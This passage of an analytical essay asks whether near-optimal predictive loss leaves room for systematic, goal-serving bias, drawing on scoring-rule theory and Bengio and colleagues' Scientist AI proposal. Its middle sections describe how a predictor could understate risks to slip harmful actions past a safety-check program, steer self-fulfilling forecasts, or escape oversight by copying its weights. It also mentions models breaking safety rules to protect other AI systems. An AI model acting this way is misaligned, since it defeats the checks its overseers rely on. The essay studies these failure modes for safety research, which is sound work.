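# Whether near-optimal predictive loss leaves room for systematic goal-serving bias

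## What a near-perfect loss score does and does not fix

A probabilistic predictor takes a question and returns a probability. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from the AI safety organisation LawZero, the example input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Language models are also predictors, and they assign a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, at each position in a text.

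Developers train such systems by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities fit the data worse. In practice, training stops short of the lowest possible loss, and many predictors come almost equally close to it. These predictors have similar average errors but can err on different inputs. The question is whether the remaining errors could consistently favour some outcome, such as one company's success or the failure of a safety check, while barely changing the loss.

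There are three views on whether a predictor with near-minimal loss can still be systematically biased toward serving a goal. On the ample-room view, such a loss leaves plenty of room for the bias. On the no-pressure view, some room exists, but nothing in training favors using it. On the single-goal view, one goal that the predictor picked up in training could produce the bias, however many separate errors that takes. Comparing these views requires a fairly exact idea of what a loss measures.

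### Why the honest probability scores best

Meteorologists worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would hedge by choosing the forecast that scored well over the one they believed. The remedy in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was to square the gap between forecast and event. If p is the stated probability of "yes" and y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the Brier score is (p − y)². Brier's original version adds the squares for rain and for no rain, which doubles the score. Ten rain forecasts in the paper score 0.19 on that scale and 0.095 on this one. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21 on the (p − y)² scale.

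Log loss is the other common choice. It equals −ln p if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) if it is no, measured in nats. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 nats if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. A forecast of exactly 1 has an infinite loss if the event does not happen. Developers train large language models on this loss, which they call cross-entropy.

Now suppose the real chance of "yes" is q. The expected Brier score of a predictor that answers p is

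q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The predictor's answer appears only in the last term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. For log loss, the slope of the expected loss as p changes is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected loss is again lowest only at the honest answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if the honest forecast does at least as well as any other, and strictly proper if no other forecast ties with it. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the loss is |p − y| and the real chance is 0.6, answering 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.48, while answering 1 has an expected loss of only 0.40.

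All this holds only if the forecast does not change the thing it forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run, which readers then help to cause by withdrawing their money. In the paper's toy simulations of a forecaster with this kind of influence, the best-scoring answer was often off by more than 5 to 10 percent.

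### Excess loss and the floor under it

Even a perfect predictor of coin tosses pays 0.693 nats a toss, for ever. That part of the loss is irreducible: it comes from the uncertainty of the event. A predictor that answers 0.6 for a fair coin pays 0.714 on average, and the extra 0.020 is its excess loss. To get the general formula, subtract the expected log loss of answering q from that of answering p:

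[−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)] − [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It weights each outcome by its probability under q, so swapping q and p generally gives a different number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the same split for proper rules in general, into an entropy that depends only on q and a divergence between q and p. For the Brier score, the divergence is (p − q)². Over many queries, the excess loss is the average of these divergences.

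So far q has been the real chance. For a predictor trained on finite data, it is safer to speak of a target distribution, the probabilities that minimise the training loss exactly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require an objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the prior belief correctly updated on the data. They stress that the posterior can itself be mistaken where data are scarce or the prior is bad. A predictor with zero excess loss therefore matches its target, but the target may not match the world. From here on, a deviation is the difference between the predictor's answer and the target's.

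Strict propriety also determines only which predictor ranks first. The order of the rest depends on the choice of rule, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose two questions have target answers of 0.5 and 0.01. One predictor errs only on the first question, answering 0.6. Another errs only on the second, answering 0.0001, which understates a one-in-a-hundred risk by a factor of a hundred. The Brier score ranks the second predictor much better, with an excess loss of 0.0001 against 0.01. Log loss ranks the first predictor better, with an excess loss of 0.020 nats against 0.036.

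The floor is known for coins but not for language, because computing it would require the distribution that the model is trying to learn. A trained model's loss gives only an upper bound on the floor, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, since a better model may always turn up. Researchers therefore fit a curve to the losses of successively larger models and extrapolate to where it flattens out. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used this method to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, while the best model in its comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the extrapolation is right, that model's excess loss is about 0.044 bits, or 0.031 nats, per byte. The estimate also depends heavily on the formula used for the curve. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two published formulas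 to models of computer code, and one implied a substantial floor while the other implied a floor near zero.

"Near-optimal" thus often describes a loss relative to a fitted curve. Comparisons between two predictors are more reliable, since the lowest achievable loss is the same for both and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

### Calibration

Calibration can be checked without knowing the lowest achievable loss. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, "yes" should be the right answer to about 70 percent of the questions for which it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Brier made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 0.8 or more, it rained half the time.

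Calibration catches that sort of overconfidence but can miss other errors. A predictor that answers 0.5 to a thousand questions, where the target is 0.3 for half of them and 0.7 for the rest, is perfectly calibrated but has an excess loss of 0.082 nats per question. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measures this remainder, called grouping loss, which together with calibration loss makes up the whole excess. Calibration also can't simply replace a proper loss as the objective. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes rare runs of events in which an honest forecaster's record happens to look poorly calibrated and a dishonest next answer would fix it.

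### One million decisions a year

The example from here on is a predictor that answers one million yes-or-no questions a year for purchasing departments. Each question is whether a certain supplier would finish a certain contract on time, and the department signs if the answer is above 0.5. The table gives four of these questions, with the answers of the target and three imperfect predictors.

| Question | Target | Random error | Systematic bias | Goal-serving deviations |
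|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A, close call | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Supplier B, close call | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Supplier A, weak case | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Supplier B, strong case | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Contracts signed | B, B | B, B | A, B, B | A, B |
| Average deviation | 0 | 0 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Average excess log loss (nats) | 0 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 | 0.0016 |

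Random errors flip some decisions each way, so over a million questions no supplier gains much on balance. A systematic bias pushes a whole class of answers in the same direction, here upward by 0.03. Deviations are goal-serving when, across many queries, they together make one outcome more likely, in this case more business for supplier A. The predictor in the last column is exact except when a decision is close, and then it shifts its answer just far enough to flip the decision. Its average deviation is zero, and its excess loss is the smallest of the three. The numbers are hand-picked, but they show that average loss does not measure who benefits from the errors.

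The word "goal" may mislead, because the definition concerns only effects. The predictor need not represent supplier A's success or aim at it. The last column could result from skewed records about supplier A, a fluke of one training run, or a goal in the ordinary sense, and the same contracts would go to the same firms in each case. Bengio and colleagues also work from behaviour. They grant that intention is hard to establish and instead offer a statistical sign of it, which is that a system reliably brings about an outcome that behaviour without that aim would almost never reach. Whether deviations are goal-serving also depends on which outcome is being considered. The uniform optimism in the fourth column does little to favour A over B, but it would help anyone who wanted more contracts signed.

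In the safety variant of the example, a checking program queries the predictor before an action goes ahead to get the probability that the action will cause some specified harm. The program blocks the action if that probability is too high, say above 1 percent. A safety-relevant query is one whose answer decides whether something possibly harmful may proceed. The guardrail in the design by Bengio and colleagues is more elaborate and compares the predicted risk of releasing an answer with that of withholding it. LawZero illustrates it with a user who asks whether certain steps would yield a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 30 percent chance that answering would cause harm, and the program returns no prediction.

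In the safety variant, overestimates and underestimates have unequal consequences. If the target is 0.02, an answer of 0.03 still blocks the action, but an answer of 0.009 lets it through. The feedback is also uneven, because no one finds out whether a blocked action would have done harm.

### Size, selection and detection

The three views disagree on three questions. The first is how much someone could achieve within a predictor's slack, the set of changes to its outputs that keep its excess loss below a stated bound. On the ample-room view, the answer is a great deal, because a small bias adds excess loss roughly in proportion to its square. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) proves something similar for debate, a scheme in which one AI system cross-examines another. For a range of biased strategies against an honest opponent, the scored objective stays within about 0.013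 of its honest value. Defenders of the no-pressure view reply that serious harm takes many errors that fit together, and that only a tiny part of the slack contains such a pattern. Defenders of the single-goal view reject that way of counting, because one goal could generate the entire pattern.

Selection means whatever could push the errors in one direction. On the no-pressure view, nothing does, provided that no training signal depends on the effects of deploying the predictor. The ample-room view does not specify a cause, only that the loss would do little to counter even a weak push. Holders of the single-goal view think the push comes from inside the predictor, from a goal that was not a training objective but arose as training improved its predictions. Bengio and colleagues discuss this possibility as an objection to their own argument, and answer that even a predictor with such a goal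 would need the same rare pattern of errors.

The ample-room view implies that the average loss won't reveal bias, so auditors must compare answers with outcomes in well-chosen groups of queries. The no-pressure view relies more on making a bad predictor unlikely than on detecting one. Bengio and colleagues concede that a search could refute their claim that dangerous predictors are rare but could not prove it. Detection is hardest under the single-goal view, since a predictor with a goal might deviate only on queries that nobody checks.

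## The case that small losses leave ample room to steer

If the target is 0.50, a predictor that answers 0.52 has an excess log loss of 0.0008 nats on that question, and one that answers 0.54 has an excess of 0.0032 nats. Doubling the deviation quadruples the excess loss. The ample-room view starts from this arithmetic, because as a deviation shrinks, its effect on decisions falls much more slowly than its effect on the loss.

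### Loss is flat near its minimum

With q for the target's answer and p for the predictor's, the slope of the expected log loss is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), as before. At a small distance x from the target, that is about x / (q(1 − q)). Adding up these slopes from 0 to a deviation d gives

excess log loss ≈ d² / (2q(1 − q)).

Under the Brier score, shifting an answer by d from its target probability raises expected loss by exactly d². Under log loss, a given shift adds the least loss when the target is 0.5 and more as the target nears 0 or 1. Raising an answer from 0.05 to 0.07 adds about four times as much loss as raising one from 0.50 to 0.52.

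In the purchasing example, suppose the target's answers to the million questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the signing threshold at 0.5, they lead to 500,000 contracts. If a predictor's answers are all 0.02 too high, every supplier with a target answer between 0.48 and 0.50 moves over the threshold. This flips 20,000 decisions and raises the average Brier score from 0.1667 to 0.1671. A shift of 0.01 would flip half as many decisions and add a quarter as much loss.

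Nearly all of that extra loss is unnecessary, since 98 percent of the shifted answers don't change the decision. If the predictor shifts only the cases just below the threshold, it flips the same 20,000 decisions and adds 0.000008 to the average Brier score, or 0.000016 nats of log loss. Chance alone moves a year's average Brier score by about 0.0002, or 25 times as much.

Moving each answer only just past 0.5 adds even less loss. Flipping every case within a distance w below the threshold then adds about w³/3 to the average Brier score. Suppose 100,000 of the questions concern supplier A, who would win 50,000 contracts on the target's answers. A predictor that moves A's cases between 0.45 and 0.50 to just above 0.5 gives A another 5,000 contracts, or 10 percent more. This raises the average Brier score over all million questions by 0.000004.

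A fair objection is that the departments hardly suffer, because every flipped case was nearly a toss-up. Suppose a department gains one unit from a contract finished on time and loses one from a late one, which makes 0.5 the right threshold. Signing a contract with a 0.49 chance of success then has an expected value of −0.02. Supplier A's 5,000 extra contracts are a 10 percent gain for A, but they reduce the departments' yearly earnings by about 250 units, or 0.1 percent of the 250,000 that the target's answers would earn them.

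The objection holds for the user but not for the third party. The number of extra contracts grows in proportion to w, while the departments' loss grows with w². The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made a similar argument in 1985 about firms that are slow to adjust prices and wages. A firm slightly off its best price loses very little, but many such firms together can noticeably change output and employment.

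Psychologists found the same flatness when they paid subjects for accurate answers, hoping self-interest would make the subjects report faithfully what they perceived or believed. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) found that proper scoring rules inevitably have quite flat maxima, so a subject can shift a response a good deal and earn almost as much. They wrote that payoffs show a subject what to do, but "they don't punish him much for not doing it." By their count, researchers had already rediscovered flat maxima, "with dismay", perhaps a dozen times.

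Unlike a paid subject, a training algorithm follows the slope of the loss, and the slope shrinks in proportion to d rather than d². Training therefore still corrects small deviations, but more weakly as they get smaller.

### A ceiling on the average shift

The quadratic formula is an approximation for small deviations, but there is also an exact limit that covers large ones. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the slope of the log loss is always at least 4 times the distance from the target. Adding up the slopes from q to p gives

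excess log loss ≥ 2(p − q)².

This is the yes-or-no case of Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when the KL divergence between them is small. Because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, a predictor with average excess loss L gives answers that differ from the target's by at most √(L/2) on average.

The table applies this to the purchasing example. The third column gives the most refusals a predictor could turn into contracts within each amount of excess loss, by lifting the closest cases just past 0.5. The last column gives the share of the target's value the departments would lose as a result.

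| Average excess loss (nats) | Ceiling on the average shift | Extra contracts, at most | Value lost by the departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2 points | 114,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | 245,000 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 500,000 | 100% |

In the bottom row, every supplier gets a contract. A predictor that answers slightly above 0.5 whenever the target is below 0.5 has an excess loss of only 0.097 nats.

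Pinsker's inequality does limit how far a bias can shift some outcomes. If a decision depends on the average of all the answers, an excess loss of 0.001 nats allows that average to shift by only about two percentage points. The inequality limits threshold decisions much less, because many small shifts can each flip a whole decision. The last column counts somewhat against the ample-room view, though. Departments that lose a quarter of the predictor's value have a good reason to investigate, so the value lost to this kind of bias is small for everyone only well below the top row. Where real predictors fall in the table has to be measured. The estimate of 0.031 nats for Kimi-K2-Base falls between the second and third rows, but it is measured per byte of text rather than per purchasing decision.

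### Concentrating the deviations

Close calls matter little in the safety variant too, where the threshold is a 1 percent risk of harm. By the operator's own standard, an action with a 1.1 percent risk is barely worse than one with a 0.9 percent risk. An action with a 20 percent risk is a different matter. If the predictor reports that risk as 0.1 percent, the excess log loss on the query is

0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.001) + 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.999) = 0.88 nats.

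That is a large error for a single query, but if it happens once in a million queries, it adds less than a millionth of a nat to the average loss. An answer of 0.9 percent would also let the action pass the check, and would add 0.45 nats to the loss on that query.

An average excess loss of 0.001 nats over a million queries adds up to 1,000 nats, and the average is the same however that total is spread across the queries. A model could understate a 20 percent risk as 0.9 percent more than 2,200 times before exceeding that total. Log loss rises slowly as the reported probability shrinks, unless it reaches exactly zero. Reporting the 20 percent risk as one in a billion adds 3.6 nats.

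This arithmetic conflicts with the description by Bengio and colleagues, who argue the other side, of a coherent pattern of errors on safety checks as "high-loss" behaviour. In one of their examples, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which they suppose would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If each of those 10,000 judgments understates a 20 percent risk as 0.9 percent, the total loss is about 4,500 nats. That averages 0.0045 nats per query over a million queries, and 0.0000045 over a billion. Ten thousand unrelated errors of the same size would add up to the same total.

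Elsewhere Bengio and colleagues accept most of this. They grant that a predictor can deviate locally without moving into a different loss band, and that after finite training it may be overconfident on rare queries. Their main argument is that harmful arrangements of such errors are rare among predictors of equal loss. That is compatible with each arrangement adding little loss.

Systems that produce text or actions by sampling can steer in an even simpler way. Suppose a system behaves exactly like the target most of the time, but does something else entirely in a randomly chosen share e of cases. It still gives every output at least (1 − e) times the probability that the target does, so its expected log loss is at most −ln(1 − e) higher than the target's. For a share of 1 percent, the limit is 0.01005 nats, whatever the other behaviour is. Log loss depends on how much probability the system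 takes from the outputs the target would produce, and hardly at all on where that probability goes.

The limit applies to a whole output, but a language model's loss is usually averaged over tokens, the words and pieces of words in a text. If each answer is 500 tokens long, replacing 1 percent of answers with anything else adds at most 0.00002 nats per token. A system that gives a million answers a day would still produce about 10,000 replacements a day.

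### When a rare outcome is worth a great deal

For most purposes, a 1 percent share of outputs has a limited effect. A 1 percent mixture can raise Supplier A's total by at most 1 percent of the contracts available. This limit disappears if rare outcomes can be arbitrarily valuable to someone. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result of this kind about fine-tuning language models. It studies a method in which a reward model scores the outputs and a penalty on the KL divergence is meant to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original.

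Their theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For any average reward, however high, and any divergence, however small, some distribution of outputs achieves that average within that divergence. The construction raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these rewards is at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most roughly (c/t) ln(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the original probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. With a light tail, the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

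The divergence in this theorem runs in the opposite direction from excess log loss. It weights outputs by how often the fine-tuned model produces them, so it grows quickly when that model produces text that the original model would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-reward text and found an example whose log-probability under the original model, Llama 2 chat, was about −1,340. Mixing in that text 1 percent of the time gives a divergence of 13.35 nats in their direction, but at most 0.01005 nats in the direction of excess log loss. An ordinary training loss therefore rises far less in response to unfamiliar behaviour than the penalty that Kwa and colleagues showed to be inadequate.

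Their experiments were more reassuring than the theorem. They sampled tens of thousands of token sequences, scored them with two open reward models, and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. The high-reward text from their search would have raised the average reward by only a few hundredths. They could not search all possible texts, but they point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem altogether. So the comparison matters mainly where a single rare output, such as wrongly approving an action, could have enormous consequences.

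### Many predictors tie

The biased predictors so far were constructed artificially, by altering the target's answers. There is evidence that ordinary training also leaves many predictors nearly tied. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. One of his examples was a regression that may use any five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and typically many of them fit almost as well as the best one but imply that different variables matter. Statisticians now call a set of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set.

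*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argued that when standard statistical methods cannot separate competing models, a developer can pick whichever is cheapest and easiest to use. That advice is sound if the models differ only in cost and ease of use, but it is riskier if they behave differently on cases the comparison didn't cover.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on data like the training data. Their simplest example of how much these predictors can differ is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate and how long a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate that depends on a single combination of the two,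 so many pairs of values fit the early data equally well. Yet the peaks predicted from these pairs can differ by orders of magnitude. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts.

D'Amour and colleagues trained larger systems repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the initial weights. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled about 75.9 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The standard deviation across copies was 0.1 percentage points on these images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary images, two copies disagreed on the label 16 percent of the time on average, despite their nearly identical scores. In a separate test, two copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina had almost the same calibration for the four camera types used in training,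 but their calibration differed markedly for a fifth type not used in training.

The closest experimental example of a systematic bias comes from 100 versions of BERT, a Google language model, trained to rate how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. They then measured how strongly each version's ratings correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the versions' agreement with human similarity ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Versions with similar scores relied on gender to very different degrees across many questions.

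D'Amour and colleagues mostly compared accuracy and similar measures, so these results don't translate directly into nats. Some of the larger differences appeared only on inputs unlike the training data. The random seeds also weren't chosen to serve a goal, and the gender associations presumably came from the training text, with the seed affecting only how strong they were. The experiments show that models with nearly equal scores can differ in consistent ways, but not that the differences serve anyone's goal.

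### Ties that more training would not break

Two predictors can follow different policies and still have exactly the same training loss. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, trained on historical records that its answers could not have influenced. The oracle might report its estimated probability of each outcome, or it might work out which report would get the best expected score and give that one. Under a proper scoring rule, the two policies give identical answers on every record, so no amount of training on the records can separate them.

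A score-maximising policy and a truthful one can differ once people read the forecasts. In one of Rubi and Johannes's examples, announcing an 80 percent chance of some event makes its chance 80 percent, and announcing 30 percent makes it 30 percent, so either forecast is accurate once published. The score-maximising policy would announce 80 percent, because its expected log loss is 0.50 nats, against 0.61 for 30 percent. The truthful policy needs a tiebreaker, which Rubi and Johannes note is left open. A tiebreaker that favoured one outcome would steer events at zero excess loss, because the event would occur with whichever probability the policy announced.

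Rubi and Johannes think training is more likely to produce the truthful policy, because the other policy requires an extra calculation that doesn't improve performance on the records. In Bengio and colleagues' design, separate code, rather than the predictor, chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts using explicit and auditable criteria.

Ties also become more common when the available data are coarse. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a treatment that helps 40 percent of patients and harms the rest. An AI system learns of an attribute that perfectly separates the two groups, but its designer knows only the overall 40 percent figure. The system could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. The report still averages to 40 percent across all patients, so it passes the designer's check, and doctors then treat exactly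 the wrong patients.

A proper loss on individual outcomes would immediately expose that report, which assigns zero probability to recoveries that happen. The example shows how much room remains when only averages are checked, as can happen when the answers to individual questions never become known. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many decisions the system can influence. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the system receives an attribute that singles out 1 percent of them, it can cause at most that 1 percent to be mistreated.

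### Existence and selection

Biased predictors with near-minimal loss provably exist. However small the allowed excess loss, one can construct a predictor that favours supplier A on enough close calls to matter, or understates a serious risk on some rare query. A proper loss averaged over many queries can rule out all such predictors only if training reaches the exact minimum. Even at that minimum, more than one forecast can remain possible when forecasts are self-fulfilling.

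The possibility of such a predictor does not show that training would produce it. If suppliers A and B face the same mix of questions, every predictor that favours A has a counterpart that favours B with exactly the same loss, so the loss alone is no reason to expect one over the other. Kwa and colleagues similarly caution that their theorem describes only one of many families of outputs that score well, and that which family results depends on how training unfolds.

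## The case that training has no reason to use that room

On the no-pressure view, a pattern of prediction errors that serves a harmful goal is so rare among possible patterns that training could produce it only by accident, unless it rewarded the pattern. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, used a rough estimate from the board game Go to show how rare purposeful behaviour is among all possible behaviours. Perhaps one move in 100 is good enough against a decent opponent, and a game takes about 100 moves, so a player choosing at random would win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs win despite these odds because their training rewards winning.

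Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of LawZero, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that building honesty into AI can make it safe. He and his colleagues develop this idea in a 2026 paper, which presents a design called Scientist AI and a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

### Training on a fixed record

The predictor's target is a posterior based on a fixed dataset. An automated process first labels direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as facts, and records everything else as a statement someone made. For example, the dataset might record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. That record is true even if the claim is false, and the predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is.

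The sorting is meant to stop the predictor from picking up goals by imitation. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text by people pursuing goals. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. In the Scientist AI design, the same text serves as evidence about the people who wrote it. Bengio and colleagues don't start from a pretrained language model, so their argument doesn't directly apply to today's chatbots.

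The training loss, the rule for updating the predictor, and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the effects of deploying the predictor. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes keeping whichever version was most accurate after release, because a predictor can become more accurate by changing what happens. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

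A system that models the effects of its own answers could learn to skew them to reduce the errors it expects later, even without any contact with the world. Bengio therefore rules out anticipated interaction as well as actual interaction. One construction in the 2026 paper splits the loss into a part that fits beliefs about how the world works to past data and a part that extends those beliefs to the future. The training algorithm prevents the second part from changing the beliefs learned through the first. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this construction meets their formal requirement.

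The predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If its answers change the world, the results can enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary observations, but they cannot affect the current run.

### When a predictor counts as dangerous

The checking program predicts the probability p of a specified harm if an answer is released and if it is withheld, and converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set threshold or more. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, whether the risk rises from 1 to 2 percent (0.70) or from one in a million to two in a million (0.69). An increase from 20 to 30 percent adds only 0.54.

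The predictor itself supplies the risk estimates, so a predictor that understates risks can get harmful answers past the check. A predictor is therefore defined as dangerous if deploying it with the check in place raises the log-odds of the harm by more than A_safe, compared with a program that withholds every answer. The designers choose the limit A_safe. As with goal-serving deviations, the cause of the errors doesn't matter.

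Both probabilities in this comparison come from the target distribution. If the data have produced a target that does not account for some way of causing harm, a predictor that causes harm in that way does not count as dangerous. The theorem therefore covers only harm that comes from departing from the target.

Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that the target would be safe under the same check. A limit on each answer does not guarantee this, because small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose 10,000 answers each add 0.001 to the log-odds of a one-in-a-million harm, and the increases add up. The chance of the harm rises to about 2 percent, although no single answer comes near a sensible threshold. The paper suggests a risk budget for the whole deployment but leaves the details to future work.

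### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance as a symmetry of training under relabellings of future events. A relabelling must leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin does. Training is consequence-invariant if each possible update to a predictor is exactly as likely as the matching update to its relabelled counterpart. A loss that favoured one of two equally likely futures would break this rule, because swapping the futures would change which predictor scored better.

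One example is a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the predictor's published answer, as long as that answer is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any answer in this range is accurate once published, so the predictor can steer the counter without losing accuracy. It could hold the counter near 5 by answering 3/4 whenever the counter is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

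Swapping up and down turns position −3 into +3, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives 0.6 at −3 must give 0.4 at +3. The policy of steering towards 5 gives 3/4 at both positions, so no invariant predictor can follow it. Steering towards zero remains possible because it is symmetrical, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. An invariant predictor could also pull the counter towards 5 from positive positions and towards −5 from negative ones. In a variant of the example, the counter moves around a circle, and a random offset after deployment sets its starting point. No position then stands out from the others, so an invariant predictor cannot steer towards any particular one.

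These limits apply to an invariant predictor, but the design requires only that the training process be invariant. A newly initialized predictor almost certainly has lopsided errors already, and Bengio and colleagues consider it too much to ask that every predictor during training be symmetrical. If the initial predictors are equally likely to lean either way, invariant training will produce predictors that steer towards 5 exactly as often as predictors that steer towards −5, but every predictor could still steer towards one or the other. Symmetry alone makes a particular bias unlikely only if it has many equally likely alternatives.

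In the purchasing example, the formal condition may not require training to treat the two suppliers alike. Suppose past records suggest that supplier A finishes 48 percent of a certain kind of contract on time and supplier B 52 percent. Swapping their futures would change the probabilities, so the swap is not a permitted relabelling. The rule that no training signal may reward A's success still protects B. Bengio and colleagues describe the exact relationship between that rule and the formal symmetry as an open question.

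### The bound, line by line

Invariance alone does not make dangerous predictors rare, so the theorem (Theorem 5.26 in the paper) uses further quantities. It divides all possible predictors into loss bands. For each band B, let s₀(B) be the dangerous share of B at initialization, sₜ(B) the dangerous share after t training steps, and pₜ(B) the chance that the predictor is in B after t steps.

R_shell is the largest value of s₀(B) across all bands. C_bad is an upper bound on enrichment, so sₜ(B) is at most C_bad times s₀(B) in every band at every step.

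| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous predictor = Σ pₜ(B) · sₜ(B) | Every predictor is in exactly one band |
| ≤ Σ pₜ(B) · C_bad · s₀(B) | Training enriches no band by more than C_bad |
| ≤ Σ pₜ(B) · C_bad · R_shell | No band starts with a dangerous share above R_shell |
| = C_bad · R_shell | The chances pₜ(B) add up to 1 |

Suppose dangerous predictors make up at most three in a million of any loss band at initialization, and training raises their share of any band by at most a factor of 100. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most three in 10,000. This limit holds however training moves predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, because it depends only on the share of dangerous predictors within each band.

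As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, this is pure algebra if C_bad exists. That premise is easy to satisfy. A share cannot exceed 1, so with a finite number of bands, if the smallest nonzero dangerous share is one in a million, a C_bad of one million always works. The bound is then at least 1, which gives the developer no information because no probability exceeds 1. The safety case therefore depends on showing that the product of C_bad and R_shell is small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither factor is directly computable in practice.

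R_shell is also hard to estimate because networks with random weights almost never predict as well as trained ones. In the low-loss bands, s₀(B) is the dangerous share of the rare random networks that do. Researchers cannot sample enough random networks to measure that share, so they need an argument about how predictors with equal loss differ.

### Rarity by multiplication

The simplest such argument is to multiply probabilities. Bengio and colleagues do this for the 10,000 wrong safety judgments in their mental-health chatbot example. If 1 percent of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

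They present this only as an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors with the whole pattern, however the errors depend on one another. This definition keeps the theorem valid but doesn't support the number, because errors with a common cause occur together far more often than multiplying their individual probabilities would predict.

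The calculation is also not very reassuring when a few errors are enough to cause harm. If each error has a 1 percent chance, about one in a million predictors will make a given set of three errors. If any of 1,000 separate sets of three would cause the harm, the share rises to about one in 1,000. If one error is enough and 300 different queries could each produce it, about 95 percent of predictors will make at least one such error.

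Bengio and colleagues exclude these cases from the start, because their safety argument covers only harms that take many errors or very large ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise says the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. The gain to supplier A fits the argument well, because it takes thousands of flipped decisions. Some harms that worry safety researchers fit less well. The paper lists escape from human oversight among the harms that need coordinated errors, but one route it gives is copying the system's weights to an outside server, which might take only a single wrongly approved action.

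### Rarity by geometry

An appendix to the paper replaces multiplication with a geometric argument. Its Theorem B.10 bounds the dangerous share of a single band after t steps by

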